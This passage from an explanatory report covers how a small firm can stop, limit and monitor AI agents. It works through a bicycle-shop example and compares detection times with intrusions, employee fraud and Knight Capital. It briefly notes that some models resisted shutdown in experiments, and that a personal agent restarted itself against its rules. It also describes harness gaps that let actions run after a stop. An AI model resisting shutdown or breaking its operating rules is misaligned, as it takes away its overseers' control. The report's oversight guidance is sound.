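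A night alarm is therefore worth having only for a detector that is rarely wrong, such as a spending limit or a missed-heartbeat check. For less reliable detectors, the software can pause the agent at night and let the owner decide in the morning whether to restart it. This works well for the stock agent because a mistaken pause delays only one set of orders.

### Five ways to stop an agent

The owner of the bicycle shop could stop an agent in at least five ways. The times below are rough estimates for a firm that knows where its controls are.

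| Method | Time needed | What can keep running | Who could do it from a phone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause the schedule or trigger | A minute or two | A run that has already started, and queued jobs | Anyone with the login |
| Close the session | Seconds | The next scheduled run, commands already sent, and other agents it has started | Usually only the person who started it, if at all |
| Revoke the credentials | 5 to 15 minutes, and sometimes up to an hour to take effect | Jobs that a service has already accepted, and copied or newly created keys | Whoever administers the accounts |
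| Freeze the payment account | Minutes in the bank's app, longer by phone | Payments already sent, and all emails and orders | The owner, or someone else the bank recognises |
| Cut the office network | A minute for someone in the building | An agent on a vendor's servers, and work already sent out | Normally nobody |

Pausing the agent is the best first step for most faults because it is quick and easy to reverse. Revoking credentials is slower but covers more, including forgotten agents. Giving each agent its own credentials helps a great deal, because if the email agent uses the owner's login, revoking it also locks the owner out of the mailbox during the incident.

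Freezing the account also blocks wages and rent. The shop seldom needs to do it, because the owner releases every payment and can stop doing so. Cutting the network makes sense only for an agent on a computer in the office. If the email agent runs inside a help-desk program on the vendor's servers, it will keep answering customers after the router is unplugged, and the owner won't be able to see what it is doing.

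Typing "stop" into the agent's chat window works only if the model reads the message between two steps and acts on it. *The Law of Stop* (2026), a legal study, argues that a stop must rest on controls that the agent cannot alter or get around. It also notes that an agent may obey a stop command without checking who sent it. An email agent with this weakness could halt for any customer who tells it to. Some models have also resisted shutdown in experiments, which is another reason to put the switch outside the agent.

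TechTarget advises that a kill switch should work in fractions of a second. An agent that deletes 470 files a second does need a switch that fast, and it would have to be automatic because no person can react in that time. In the case of the wrong delivery dates, cutting the stopping time from 20 minutes to one second would have changed almost nothing, because the fault had already lasted almost five days.

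### Work that continues after the stop

An agent's software may report that it has stopped a command that is still running. In *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (2026), a study of the software that surrounds a model, the testers interrupted an agent during a 30-second command. The software immediately reported that it had aborted the command, but in all three trials the command ran to the end and had its full effect.

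In *Stop Means Stop*, Khan (2026) tested the controls of six widely used toolkits for building agents. Users would expect nothing more to happen after a cancellation or timeout, and nothing sensitive to happen while the agent waits for approval. None of the six toolkits fully met this standard. With some, an action took effect after the software had reported the run as cancelled or timed out.

When an agent requested several actions in the same step, the approval controls held only those that needed approval and let the rest go ahead. For example, a shop's email agent might ask to refund £200, which needs the owner's approval, and to email the customer that the refund is on its way. The software holds the refund but sends the email, so if the owner then refuses the refund, the customer has already read that it is coming. All five toolkits that can ask for approval before an action had this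 gap. When Khan ran live models on unmodified software, an action went ahead this way in 215 of 1,200 runs. In more natural customer-service tasks, the models made their changes one at a time, so the problem did not occur, and it is probably rarer in everyday use than that rate suggests.

Stop controls differ between toolkits. According to the comparison in *Airlock* (2026), CrewAI has no stop or cancel command, only limits on time and the number of steps. In Microsoft's Semantic Kernel, agents that have already received a message keep working after a cancellation. Under MCP, a common standard for connecting agents to tools, a program that receives a cancellation "is not obligated to actually stop the work". A small firm seldom chooses its toolkit, but it can ask the vendor what happens to an email or order already in progress when somebody presses stop.

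Some work continues after an agent is stopped because the agent has already handed it to another system. *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) describes an agent that has placed a job in a queue and made a reservation with an outside provider. The operator then cancels the task, revokes the credential and sees the program exit. The shutdown appears to have worked, but the queue has already accepted the job, and another machine can still turn the reservation into a purchase. In the paper's small scripted tests, a scheduled action went through in both runs that only cancelled the task. It also went through when the operator blocked new permissions but not the action itself. It failed in both runs where the service that would carry it out was set to refuse it.

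For the bicycle shop, the receiving services are the mail provider, the bank and the suppliers. If the stock agent has scheduled an order for 10,000 brake pads to go out at 8 a.m., the owner has to delete the scheduled message or phone the supplier. Zhu and Wang also point out that a credential can be used to create others, so the owner should check the list of active keys and not just remove the familiar one.

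*Safe AI Evaluation* (2026) notes that saved instructions and changed settings also outlast an agent, since other programs may keep using them. It warns that stopping one agent can trigger further activity, for example when another program is set to restart whatever stops.

A restart loop of this kind hit a personal agent in March 2026. *how i took myself offline* (2026), an account in the agent's own voice, begins with the agent restarting itself at 02:01, against its rules. At 02:37 a nightly update replaced the agent's code, but the update script lacked permission to restart the service. By 10:18 the software was repeatedly killing and restarting the agent. The agent was unusable for more than 40 minutes. The loop also used so much of the agent's messaging allowance that Telegram restricted it for about another 20 minutes after the repair. An alert sent through the same account would probably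 not have got through either.

Silence right after a stop is therefore weak evidence that the agent has stopped. Zhu and Wang's system has three possible answers: stopped, not stopped and unknown. It never changes "unknown" to "stopped" just because time has passed. The shop's owner can do something similar by sending the email agent a test question, then checking the sent folder, purchase orders and payment queue for anything dated after the stop.

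### Automatic stops

A spending cap needs nobody awake. At $6,531 a day, the DN42 agent would have reached a $50 cap in about 11 minutes. But the cap has to know what the agent has spent. If it relies on figures that are some hours old, then

total spent = cap + spending per hour × delay in hours.

| Delay in the spending figures | Total spent under a $50 cap |
|---|---|
| None | $50 |
| 1 hour | $322 |
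| 8 hours | $2,227 |
| 24 hours | $6,581 |

A spending cap works if it counts spending before it happens, as a prepaid balance does, or limits what the agent can rent. Wiggers reports a one-day delay in cloud billing, so a cap based on the bill would not have saved the hobbyist any money. A cloud "budget" may be even weaker, because some budgets only send an email when recorded spending passes a chosen figure. A low limit on the firm's bank card doesn't solve the problem either, since a provider that charges after use can still demand the money.

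Rate limits restrict how often an agent can act. They can contain a sudden flood of actions, but not a fault that proceeds at a normal pace. The bicycle shop's email agent sends about 8 replies an hour. A limit of 20 an hour would allow up to 1,280 over the 64-hour weekend, more than twice the usual 530, so it would not stop the agent from sending wrong delivery dates. A limit of £2,000 a night on purchase orders is more useful, because it limits the damage from a weekend's three runs to £6,000.

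Time limits stop runs that go on too long, but they do little for an email agent that finishes in two or three steps. Khan found that an action can still take effect after the limit. One toolkit handled this better by not allowing a time limit on a tool it could not interrupt.

An agent can also be set up to stop unless someone renews its permission. Zhu and Wang mention short-lived credentials as a way to limit how long an agent can act after its controller has gone. If the stock agent's permission expired every 24 hours, a fault that began on Friday night could not last until Monday unless someone renewed the permission on Saturday. But daily renewal soon becomes a habit, and an owner who renews without looking gains very little. A program that renews the permission automatically removes even that check. It seems better to ask for renewal weekly and show the past week's orders on the same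 screen.

Automatic stops can fail like any other detector, so the firm has to decide what happens when they do. *When a Commit Guard Cannot Run, It Must Block* (2026) is a programmer's account of a guard that checked code changes. The guard had become weaker, and only a later audit showed for how long, because its output was equally quiet whether or not it was protecting anything. The programmer's rule is that a guard that cannot run must block the action. The guard also needs a separate health check to confirm that its rules are present, that its software is installed and that other programs call it. It is common to let the action go ahead instead. According to *Airlock*, CrewAI does this after some errors in the check it runs before each action.

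Blocking is clearly the right choice for payments and deletions, but less clearly so for routine emails, because a broken guard would leave every customer without an answer.

### How many firms can stop their agents

Two surveys from late 2026 suggest that many companies could not stop an agent quickly. *AI Agents Can Do Many Things, But Who's In Control?* (International Business Times, 2026) reports that EY, a consulting firm that advises companies on AI, found that fewer than half of CEOs believed their organisation could shut down an agent immediately if something went wrong. In the same research, 99% of organisations that used agents reported incidents or near misses, but that category is too broad for the figure to mean much.

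The other survey comes from Salt Security, which sells security software. Radar Digital's *Only 17.5% can stop AI agents, survey says* reports that 17.5% could interrupt agents automatically and 12.5% fully tracked what their agents did. The title overstates the result, because a company without an automatic stop may still have someone who can stop its agents manually. The 17.5% is therefore compatible with EY's figure.

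Both sponsors benefit when companies worry about control. Neither figure shows how many companies had tried to stop an agent, so a CEO's belief that the company could do so may be untested. The closest evidence on small firms comes from the British government's survey, which found incident plans that were incomplete or untested. Plans for stopping an agent are unlikely to be better.

A ten-person firm with three agents, all set up by one person, might find it easier to stop an agent than a bank would, but that person may be the only one with the passwords. The AWS guide describes five levels of preparation. At the lowest, whoever first notices a failure deals with it, with no written procedure. At the third, staff talk through an emergency together, and at the fourth they rehearse it from start to finish on a test copy. The guide was written for much larger customers, but a small firm can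 run a drill on a quiet morning by asking the second person on its list to stop the email agent from a phone, and timing it. TechTarget recommends checking during such a drill that the agent's credentials have stopped working.

### The cost of stopping a healthy agent

A kill switch that costs nothing to use would justify stopping at the slightest doubt. In practice the firm loses the agent's work. Let p be the chance that the fault is real, C the cost of stopping a healthy agent, and H the harm that stopping prevents if the fault is real. Stopping is worthwhile if p × H is greater than (1 − p) × C, which means

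p > C/(C + H).

Suppose an alert arrives at the bicycle shop on Friday evening. If the owner pauses the email agent until Monday, about 530 customers will wait for an answer, which might cost the shop £300 in lost sales and overtime. Suppose also each wrong reply costs £10.

| If the fault is real | Harm prevented by stopping | Stop if the chance of a real fault is above |
|---|---|---|
| 2% of replies are wrong | about £110 | 73% |
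| Every reply is wrong | about £5,300 | 5% |

The owner should therefore stop the agent on a faint suspicion that every reply is wrong, but needs to be fairly sure before stopping it over an occasional mistake. A monitor should not be able to stop the agent on its own if only 3% of its alarms are real, because such an alarm would not justify a stop in either row. Wu reports that the personal assistant's automatic checker twice confidently but wrongly reported a fault in a mechanism it guards. If the checker had been able to switch things off, it could have stopped that mechanism needlessly.

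A milder stop lowers C. TechTarget describes a soft pause, which suspends the suspicious task and leaves the rest of the system running. The email agent could keep drafting replies while the software holds them. On Monday the staff would read the drafts and send the good ones, which takes much less time than writing 530 emails. If the alert concerned only replies about deliveries, the shop could stop just those.

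Restarting a stopped agent can repeat actions it has already taken. If the owner halts the stock agent after it has ordered from three of five suppliers, the next run may order from all five. Khan found that in one design, actions taken before a pause happened again when the run resumed. *Airlock* lists toolkits whose replay function repeats every later step. *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025) recommends that any means of interrupting agents come with a safe way to resume them, in case the interruption was a mistake. At the bicycle shop, someone would need to check which orders, refunds and payments went out before the stop, and remove them from the list before restarting the agent.

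## What security breaches, fraud and trading losses teach about detection

Few figures exist on how long AI agents' failures go unnoticed, but investigators in other fields have collected such figures for years. In the computer break-ins that one large security company investigated in 2025, the median time before the victim found out was 14 days. The median employee fraud lasts 12 months. At the trading firm Knight Capital in 2012, senior staff saw something odd almost immediately, but the firm took 45 minutes to stop its software and lost more than $460 million.

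These figures can't serve as estimates for the bicycle shop, because intruders hide, dishonest employees work slowly and fear being caught, and Knight's software completed more than a thousand trades a second. Some of the remedies still apply to agents because they don't depend on concealment, fear of being caught or the speed of the failure.

### The phases of a security incident

NIST, the US standards institute, publishes guidance on handling security incidents, known as SP 800-61. The current version is by Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues (2025), in *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management*. It divides the work into six functions, shown here with examples from the bicycle shop:

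| Function | Purpose | Example at the bicycle shop |
|---|---|---|
| Govern | Set and monitor the policy on risk | The owner decides which agents may spend money |
| Identify | Understand the current risks | Someone lists every agent's credentials |
| Protect | Use safeguards | The owner releases each payment |
| Detect | Find and analyse possible attacks | An employee notices wrong delivery dates |
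| Respond | Act on an incident | The owner pauses the email agent |
| Recover | Restore what the incident affected | Staff send customers the right dates and restart the agent |

Detection latency falls under the Detect function, and stopping time falls under Respond. The previous version of the guidance, from 2012, described a cycle in which a firm prepared, handled an incident, reviewed it and prepared better for the next one. That suited a time when incidents were rare and usually over within a day or two. Recovery now often takes weeks or months, so Nelson and colleagues recommend sharing lessons as soon as they emerge. On Tuesday afternoon, the bicycle shop's owner should tell whoever answers the phone about the wrong dates, rather than waiting until after the repair on Thursday.

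The guidance defines an incident as something that endangers information or computer systems "without lawful authority", or that violates the law or a security policy. All seven of its examples involve an attacker. If an agent used its own permissions to send a wrong delivery date, that might not count as an incident.

The guidance is meant for organisations of any size, but it no longer explains how to carry out each step, because the details change too often and vary too much. A ten-person firm therefore gets a good list of aims but has to find the instructions elsewhere.

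### How long intruders go unnoticed

Mandiant investigates break-ins for the organisations that suffer them. In the targeted attacks it investigated in 2025, the median dwell time, from break-in to discovery, was 14 days, up from 11 in 2024, according to its *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026). The median was still far below the 146 days that SecurityWeek reports for 2015.

Victims were the first to find evidence of the intrusion in 52% of the 2025 cases, up from 43% in 2024. An outside organisation told the victim in 34% of cases, and the attacker did in the other 14%. Attackers mostly reveal themselves to demand a ransom. In cases involving ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays, the attacker told the victim 44% of the time.

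Dwell time can therefore be short because the attacker was in a hurry, even if the victim was not alert. The median also depends on the mix of attacks. Mandiant says the median rose to 14 days largely because of spies and North Korean IT workers, who take jobs at foreign companies under false identities. Both groups had a median dwell time of 122 days.

According to longform.social, victims who found the intrusion themselves did so after a median of nine days, compared with 25 days when someone outside told them. Outsiders mostly report intrusions that the victim has already missed, so these cases would last longer even if outsiders reported everything promptly. The 16-day difference therefore cannot be read as the time that internal monitoring saves.

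The same effect could occur at the bicycle shop. Suppose a fault in its payments begins on the day a supplier's statement arrives. The owner reviews the payments every seven days, with a 50% chance of catching the fault each time, and the next statement, on day 28, always reveals it. The owner finds seven out of eight such faults, after 11 days on average, and the statement reveals the eighth after 28 days. The statement looks slow only because it reveals faults the owner has already missed three times, and those faults would last even longer without it.

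The security company Sophos reports much shorter dwell times. Sophos (2025) gave a median of two days, and IT-Online reports three days for the 2026 edition. IT-Online calls this a decline, which is hard to reconcile with the earlier figure unless the two medians count different cases. The decline is attributed partly to faster reactions by defenders, especially those who pay an outside team to watch their systems. Sophos also found that organisations with proactive monitoring detected attacks sooner. But Sophos sells such monitoring, and the firms that buy it may be more careful in other ways too.

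None of these medians is specific to small firms. Sophos probably has more small customers than Mandiant, but the two companies also see different attacks, so the gap between 3 and 14 days doesn't show that small firms notice sooner.

### An intruder hides and an agent usually doesn't

Some attackers in Mandiant's cases cleared system logs and disguised their changes to files. A failing agent usually leaves its log intact, as the shop's email agent did with the wrong delivery dates, and doesn't change its behaviour when someone starts checking. The same amount of checking should therefore expose an agent's failure sooner than an intruder.

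Failing agents more closely resemble the intruders who stay longest. These intruders often use genuine credentials and the system's own tools, so their activity looks like ordinary administration. A failing agent's activity also looks like ordinary work, though it is not disguised.

Cases involving BRICKSTORM, a program that gives attackers a hidden way back in, had an average dwell time of 393 days, but many organisations keep logs for only 90 days, so they can't find out how the attacker first got in. Similarly, a firm with short logs can't tell when a long agent failure began. Mandiant recommends copying logs to separate long-term storage and raising an alarm if logging unexpectedly stops. The alarm is a form of heartbeat check, and it would work just as well for an agent whose log had failed by accident.

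### How long employee fraud lasts

The Association of Certified Fraud Examiners (ACFE) surveys its members every two years about people who defraud their own employers. For *Occupational Fraud 2026* (2026), each examiner described the largest case they had investigated between January 2024 and September 2025. The investigation had to be complete, and the examiner had to be reasonably sure who had committed the fraud. The survey produced 2,402 usable cases from 143 countries and territories.

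The median fraud lasted 12 months, the same as in the previous two editions and down from 18 months in 2016. A third of the frauds were detected within six months, and their median loss was $40,000. The 5% that lasted more than five years had a median loss of $1,115,000.

These figures cover only large frauds that somebody eventually found. Employers may discover small thefts sooner, or may never investigate them. The 12-month figure could therefore be too high or too low for employee fraud in general.

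More frauds came to light through tips than in any other way:

| How the fraud came to light | Share of cases | Median duration |
|---|---|---|
| Tip | 43% | 12 months |
| Internal audit | 15% | 12 months |
| Management review | 13% | 12 months |
| Account reconciliation | 5% | 8 months |
| Automated monitoring of transactions or data | 3% | 7 months |
| Surveillance or monitoring | 2% | 6 months |
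| External audit | 2% | 18 months |
| Notification by law enforcement | 2% | 24 months |

Employees gave 55% of the tips and outsiders such as customers and suppliers gave 34%, so outside tips exposed about 15% of all the frauds. Reconciliation and the two kinds of monitoring were quicker than tips, but together they found only 10% of the frauds. The 24 months for law enforcement probably reflects the same effect as the supplier's statement, since the police mostly alert employers to frauds that internal checks have missed.

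ACFE also compared the duration of frauds at organisations with and without 18 controls. The table groups controls that had the same result:

| Control | Median duration with it | Median duration without it |
|---|---|---|
| Surprise audits | 8 months | 16 months |
| Proactive data monitoring | 9 months | 16 months |
| Management review | 10 months | 18 months |
| Formal assessment of fraud risks | 10 months | 15 months |
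| Job rotation or compulsory holidays; rewards for whistleblowers | 8 months | 12 months |
| Fraud training for managers | 11 months | 16 months |
| Dedicated fraud team | 11 months | 15 months |
| Code of conduct; internal audit department; managers certifying the accounts | 12 months | 18 months |
| Hotline for tips | 12 months | 17 months |
| External audit of financial controls | 12 months | 16 months |
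| External audit of the accounts; independent audit committee; fraud training for employees; anti-fraud policy | 12 months | 15 months |
| Employee support programmes | 12 months | 12 months |

### Why the controls may deserve less credit

This table shows correlations, which don't establish what each control achieves. Frauds are six months shorter at employers with a code of conduct, but the code itself is unlikely to be how they were found. More likely, these employers also have auditors, separate finance staff and managers who read the accounts.

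Size is one reason the comparison between organisations with and without a hotline can mislead. Organisations with fewer than 100 staff supplied 22% of the cases, and only 24% of them had a hotline, compared with 85% of larger ones. Small organisations therefore made up about 59% of those without a hotline but only about 7% of those with one, so comparing the two groups largely means comparing small employers with large ones. If small employers take longer to find fraud for some other reason, hotlines will look effective even if they make no difference.

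ACFE is usually careful to write that controls are "associated with" quicker detection, but it makes one stronger claim that its figures don't support. It says employees whose organisations gave fraud training were more than twice as likely to submit a useful tip, because 71% of the employees who gave tips worked at such organisations. But 67% of all the organisations in the study gave the training, so the expected share would be about 67% if training made no difference. On these figures, employees with training were only about 1.2 times as likely to give a tip as those without.

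Controls such as surprise audits and management review plausibly shorten frauds, because somebody looks at the work. Researchers could measure how much surprise audits shorten them by introducing the audits at randomly chosen firms, but not by surveying past cases.

### Fraud in small organisations

Small organisations had the highest median loss of any size group, at $126,000, though the median for organisations with 10,000 or more staff was almost the same, at $123,000. A loss of that size matters much more to a small firm. The study doesn't break down durations by organisation size, so it can't show whether small organisations also took longer to notice.

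Smaller organisations were far less likely to have the controls associated with shorter frauds. Only 16% carried out surprise audits, compared with 52% of larger organisations, and 17% used proactive data monitoring, compared with 58%. Management review was more common, at 41%. It is probably the most realistic of the three for the bicycle shop, since the owner already reads some of the agents' work.

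Frauds involving false or inflated bills made up 28% of cases at small organisations and 18% at larger ones. They lasted a median of 14 months. The shop's invoice agent could cause similar losses by mistakenly paying the wrong supplier or paying the same invoice twice, and the warning signs in the accounts would be much the same.

### An employee has something to fear

A surprise audit may work partly because people who fear being caught stop stealing or never start. An agent that misreads invoices will misread them just as often when an audit is likely. Auditing an agent would therefore help only through what the auditor finds, so the benefit could be much smaller than the table suggests.

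In 84% of the cases, the fraudster had shown at least one warning sign in their behaviour, most often living beyond their apparent means. Such signs probably prompt some of the tips from colleagues. Agents don't show signs like these outside their work, so colleagues would have to notice something wrong in the work itself. The 43% of cases found through tips is therefore probably too high a figure for agents, at least where staff rarely see their output.

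Fraudsters try harder to hide their work than a failing agent does. Only 11% of the cases involved no concealment, and in 39% the fraudster created false paper documents. An agent can also produce a false record, as Wu's assistant did when it turned error messages into news, but it doesn't do so to deceive the person who checks it. Checking records against the bank statement is therefore likely to expose a mistake sooner than a fraud designed to pass that check.

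The greatest difference is how fast the losses grow. ACFE puts the typical fraud at $9,400 a month, or about $13 an hour. The agent that scanned the hobby network DN42 spent about $272 an hour, roughly 20 times as fast. Monthly reconciliation can limit the damage from a slow fraud, but at that rate the agent could have spent almost $200,000 between checks.

### Forty-five minutes at Knight Capital

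In automated trading, losses can build up much faster than that. Knight Capital handled about a tenth of all trading in listed US shares. The most detailed account of its failure on 1 August 2012 is an order from its regulator, the SEC, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013). Knight settled the case without admitting or denying the findings. The order describes how the loss happened, but because it covers a single extreme failure, it can't show how long such failures usually last.

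Knight was adding new code to the system that sent its customers' orders to the stock exchanges. The system's servers still held Power Peg, an old feature that Knight had stopped using in 2003. Power Peg split a large order into small ones, counted the shares bought or sold, and stopped when the order was complete. In 2005 Knight moved the counting function elsewhere and did not retest Power Peg. The new code reused the switch that had once turned Power Peg on.

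| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| From 27 July | A technician copies the new code to seven of the eight servers and misses the last |
| 1 August, 8:01 | An internal system sends the first of 97 emails with the error "Power Peg disabled" |
| 9:30 | The market opens, and the eighth server starts sending small orders without stopping |
| Around 9:30 | Senior staff see unusually large holdings building up in one account |
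| During the next 45 minutes | Staff remove the new code from the seven healthy servers, which then fail in the same way |
| About 10:15 | Knight stops the orders |

The system turned 212 customer orders into 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it had not meant to buy and had sold another $3.15 billion by mistake. Getting out of these positions cost more than $460 million, or about $10 million for each minute the fault lasted. The SEC (2013) also announced a $12 million penalty.

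The 97 emails went to a group of staff during the 89 minutes before trading began. Knight had not designed them as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them when they arrived. The emails named the system and the old feature, so they could have led someone to the fault before it cost anything. Nobody used them to find the cause after the market opened either. A ten-person firm can make the same mistake by sending its agent's error messages to an inbox full of routine notices.

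### Why seeing the fault didn't stop it

If senior staff recognised that something was wrong when they saw the holdings, most of the 45 minutes passed between detecting the problem and stopping the system. Faster detection after the market opened would have saved little unless somebody was also ready to disconnect the system.

Knight's main risk-monitoring tool made that decision harder. It relied on a person watching a screen, sent no alerts and did not display the limits they were meant to enforce. When trading was heavy, its figures were late and wrong. The account held trades from several sources, so staff could not quickly tell where the new ones came from.

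The account had a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected it to the system that sent the orders. If all the unwanted trades had gone through that account at an even pace, they would have passed the limit in less than a second. An automatic stop could have prevented nearly all of the loss, whereas a person who noticed the fault immediately would still have needed time to act. Comparing the number of orders entering the system with the number leaving it would also have exposed the fault, but Knight had no such check.

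Staff had no procedure for a serious incident and no guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system. They tried to repair it while it was trading. They removed the newest change, which is often a sensible repair, but this put the old, faulty feature back in use on the seven healthy servers. The bicycle shop's owner could make a similar mistake by restoring an agent's previous instructions while it is still answering customers. Pausing the agent first is safer, because the owner can do that without knowing the cause of the problem.

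Knight had also had a warning in October 2011, when it lost nearly $7.5 million because one of its trading desks kept using data from a weekend test after the market reopened. Knight changed the system involved but did not broadly review its protection against mistaken orders.

The Knight case is a poor guide to how long most agent failures would go unnoticed. Knight's losses were enormous, and people who understood them could see them on a screen during office hours. An error such as a wrong delivery date is small and much harder to notice. The case is much more relevant to agents that can spend money or delete files without a limit.

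### Which lessons apply to agents

Reports from outsiders are useful in any of these settings when harm builds up slowly, whatever the cause. A customer with a missing parcel, for example, complains whether a thief or a software fault is to blame. Such reports are too slow when the harm is sudden, as with Knight's trading losses or a deletion.

An agent can also interfere with these reports. Among the whistleblowers in ACFE's study who used a formal channel, 46% used a web form, 34% email and 23% the telephone, with some using more than one. If the bicycle shop's web form sends messages to the shared inbox, the email agent will receive reports from the two most common channels.

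Separation of duties means no single person or program can both start and complete an important action. The SEC found that a simple check of the new code by a second person could have prevented Knight's losses. The evidence from fraud is less direct, because separation of duties is not one of the 18 controls. Frauds by owners and executives lasted a median of 23 months, compared with 8 months for those by ordinary employees, perhaps because senior people can more easily override other people's checks.

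Requiring a second check before an agent acts works at any speed and doesn't depend on fear of punishment, but the checker has to be independent. Frauds by three or more people caused a median loss of $324,000, compared with $55,000 for people acting alone, probably in part because people who work together can get around controls. Two agents that run on the same model could get around a check without colluding, by making the same mistake. A bookkeeper with the supplier's statement is a better second check on the invoice agent than another copy of that agent.

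A rehearsed procedure for stopping an agent can also be used whatever caused the failure. The evidence for rehearsing comes mostly from Knight, which had no rehearsed procedure. Its losses show how expensive being unprepared can be, but not how much a rehearsal would have saved. A drill still seems worthwhile because it costs a small firm almost nothing.

Other lessons from fraud have to be adapted for agents. Surprise reviews won't deter an agent's mistakes, but reviewing work chosen at random still gives the owner a representative sample. Compulsory holidays expose some frauds because someone else has to do the absent person's job. A shop would have to arrange a similar check on an agent, for example by having an employee enter a morning's invoices without it and comparing the results with the agent's.

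Codes of conduct and watching for suspicious behaviour have no obvious equivalent for an agent. The medians of 14 days and 12 months don't apply to agents either, because they depend on how well people hide and how fast they work. A shop would learn more about its own detection time from planting one false invoice than from either figure.

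## A workable oversight routine without security staff

The bicycle shop's owner can spare 20 minutes each working day, but checking everything the three agents produce would take 29.5 hours a week. The shop can prevent much of the harm if a person approves risky actions before they happen and someone checks a sample of the rest. The routine below takes 130 minutes a week, and the owner does a little over 80 of those minutes. The times, prices and error rates are assumptions, so another firm would need to use its own.

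### Sorting the agents' actions

Partnership on AI, a nonprofit coalition of companies and research groups, uses an agent's stakes, reversibility and affordances to judge how closely it needs watching. Stakes are how serious a failure could be, and reversibility is how easily someone could correct it. Affordances are what the agent's design allows it to do, such as choosing its own tools or remembering earlier sessions. In a small firm, this mostly means the people, systems and money the agent can affect.

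The coalition's examples of irreversible actions include financial transactions, deletions and sent messages. If every irreversible action had to wait for approval, someone would have to read all 1,400 emails a week, so the shop also has to consider the stakes. A wrong delivery date is annoying but easy to correct, while a promised refund costs money and may be binding.

| Action | Stakes | Reversible? | Reach | What the shop does |
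|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer a delivery question | Low | No, but a correction is cheap | One customer | Caps replies at 20 an hour and reads a sample |
| Promise a refund above £50 | Medium | Not easily | One customer and the shop's money | Holds the draft for the owner |
| Enter an invoice | Low | Yes, until payment | The accounts | Reads a sample |
| Prepare a payment to new or changed bank details | High | Not after payment | The bank account | Holds it until the bookkeeper has phoned the supplier |
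| Order up to £2,000 of stock in a night | Medium | Until the supplier ships it | Several suppliers | Delays the orders until 10 a.m. on the next working day |
| Order more than that | High | Until the supplier ships it | Several suppliers | Holds the orders for the owner |
| Delete records | High | No | Every record the agent can open | Withholds the permission |

The delay on stock orders is for the kind of error described in IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), guidance from Singapore's technology regulator. In its example, an agent invents one stock figure, and the orders placed in later steps are far too large or too small. A limit and a delay would contain the excess orders but would not help with a shortage.

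The framework also describes how Dayos, which sells automation software, sorts its agent's work in a similar way. The company scored each type of internal IT request by how bad a mistake would be, whether someone could undo it, and whether a person could realistically review each step. The agent handles 60% of requests, such as password resets, without an engineer. For another 30%, it proposes a solution for an engineer to approve. It doesn't touch the remaining 10%, such as security changes.

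A reviewer at Dayos audits a sample of the automated requests "biweekly". If that means every two weeks and each audit has a 50% chance of catching a fault, a fault goes unnoticed for 21 days on average. Dayos accepts this because it considers these requests fully reversible. But they include requests for access, and cancelling access doesn't undo what someone read in the meantime. A firm that sorts its automated actions by reversibility should also consider what could happen before anyone reverses them.

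### The weekly routine

| Task | Who | When | Minutes a week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read 10 sent replies beside the order, the courier's data and the returns policy | Owner | Every working day | 50 |
| Decide on about 10 held refunds | Owner | As they arrive | 10 |
| Compare one invoice with its payment | Owner | Every working day | 10 |
| Look over the delayed stock orders | Owner | Every working day before 10 a.m. | 10 |
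| Check about 5 invoices with new or changed bank details | Bookkeeper | Every working morning | 15 |
| Match payments with bank and supplier statements, and count some shelves | Bookkeeper | Once a week | 20 |
| Look at the agents' activity on a phone | Owner and deputy in turn | Saturday at 17:00 | 5 |
| Test alarms and backups, rehearse a stop, and record incidents | Deputy | 10 minutes a week on average | 10 |
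| **Total** | | | **130** |

Eight of the owner's ten replies are about deliveries, where this agent makes most of its mistakes. The other two are picked at random from everything else. Srikumar argues in *We Can't Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here's What It Will Take* that limits on an agent work only against failures that someone can predict, and that monitoring is for the others. Two emails a day is very little monitoring, but it gives the owner some chance of seeing a fault that nobody expected.

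The shop also keeps a tally sheet by the phone. Whoever answers marks the subject of each complaint, and the owner investigates when the same subject comes up twice. This takes no extra reading, and it brings to the owner's attention a repeated complaint that three employees might each dismiss after hearing it once.

The routine does not include setting up the holds, limits and alarms, which might take a day or two if the software supports them. If the email program cannot hold refund replies, the shop could remove the agent's access to refunds and have it pass messages about refunds to a person.

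### Three likely failures

Each of the three agents has a different likely failure, and a different check catches it:

- **Email agent:** it gives wrong dates in 4 of the 40 replies about deliveries each day. The owner reads eight of the 40 carefully and spots half of the errors in them. Without the routine, one affected customer in 20 phones after three days, and the staff act on the third call. Each wrong reply costs £10.
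- **Invoice agent:** it copies the wrong bank details from one invoice in 100. The accounting program compares them with a supplier list that the agent cannot edit, and holds any that differ. Without the routine, the first unpaid supplier complains after 30 days. The average invoice is £300.
- **Stock agent:** its password expires, so it stops ordering. An outside heartbeat service texts the owner at 8 a.m., including at weekends, and someone reads the text by 9. Without the routine, the shop notices when popular parts run out after a fortnight.

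| Failure | Detection latency with the routine | Harm by then | Detection latency without it | Harm by then |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong delivery dates | 3.5 days | 14 wrong replies, £140 | 18 days | 72 wrong replies, £720 |
| Wrong bank details | Until the next working morning | No money sent | 30 days | About 6 wrong payments, £1,800 |
| Stock orders stop | 7 hours | One night's orders go out late | 14 days | 14 missed runs and empty shelves |

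The 3.5-day figure comes from the review formula, includes weekends, and depends on careful reading. If the owner skims the replies and spots only 15% of the errors, the latency rises to about 12 days and the number of wrong replies to 46.

The other two results depend much less on anyone's attention, so the shop should set up the bank-details check and the heartbeat service before trying to improve how carefully the owner reads.

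### A failure the routine would miss

Suppose a supplier renames a brake pad, and the email agent searches the stock list only for the new name. The shop has 40 of the pads on the shelf, but when customers ask for one, the agent tells them the shop doesn't sell it, and they buy it elsewhere.

Nobody complains, because a customer has no reason to doubt the answer. The agent has sent no wrong payment, and the shelf count agrees with the stock list. Even if one of the emails the owner checks at random is about the pad, the empty search result beside it appears to confirm the reply. If the shop loses two sales a day with a profit of £10 each, the fault costs £600 a month.

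A mechanic might recognise the error immediately. Once a month, the shop could ask a mechanic to email the agent about five parts that are on the shelf. This check would catch the fault, but only because someone has now thought of it. The next fault of this kind could be a wrong answer about sizes or opening hours.

### Testing the alarms

Wu tests each safeguard by deliberately breaking something. IMDA gives similar advice for OpenClaw, a popular program for running a personal agent: before using it, try actions that it should not be able to take. The bicycle shop can plant one fault a week, so that it tests everything on this list every five weeks:

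| Planted fault | What should happen |
|---|---|
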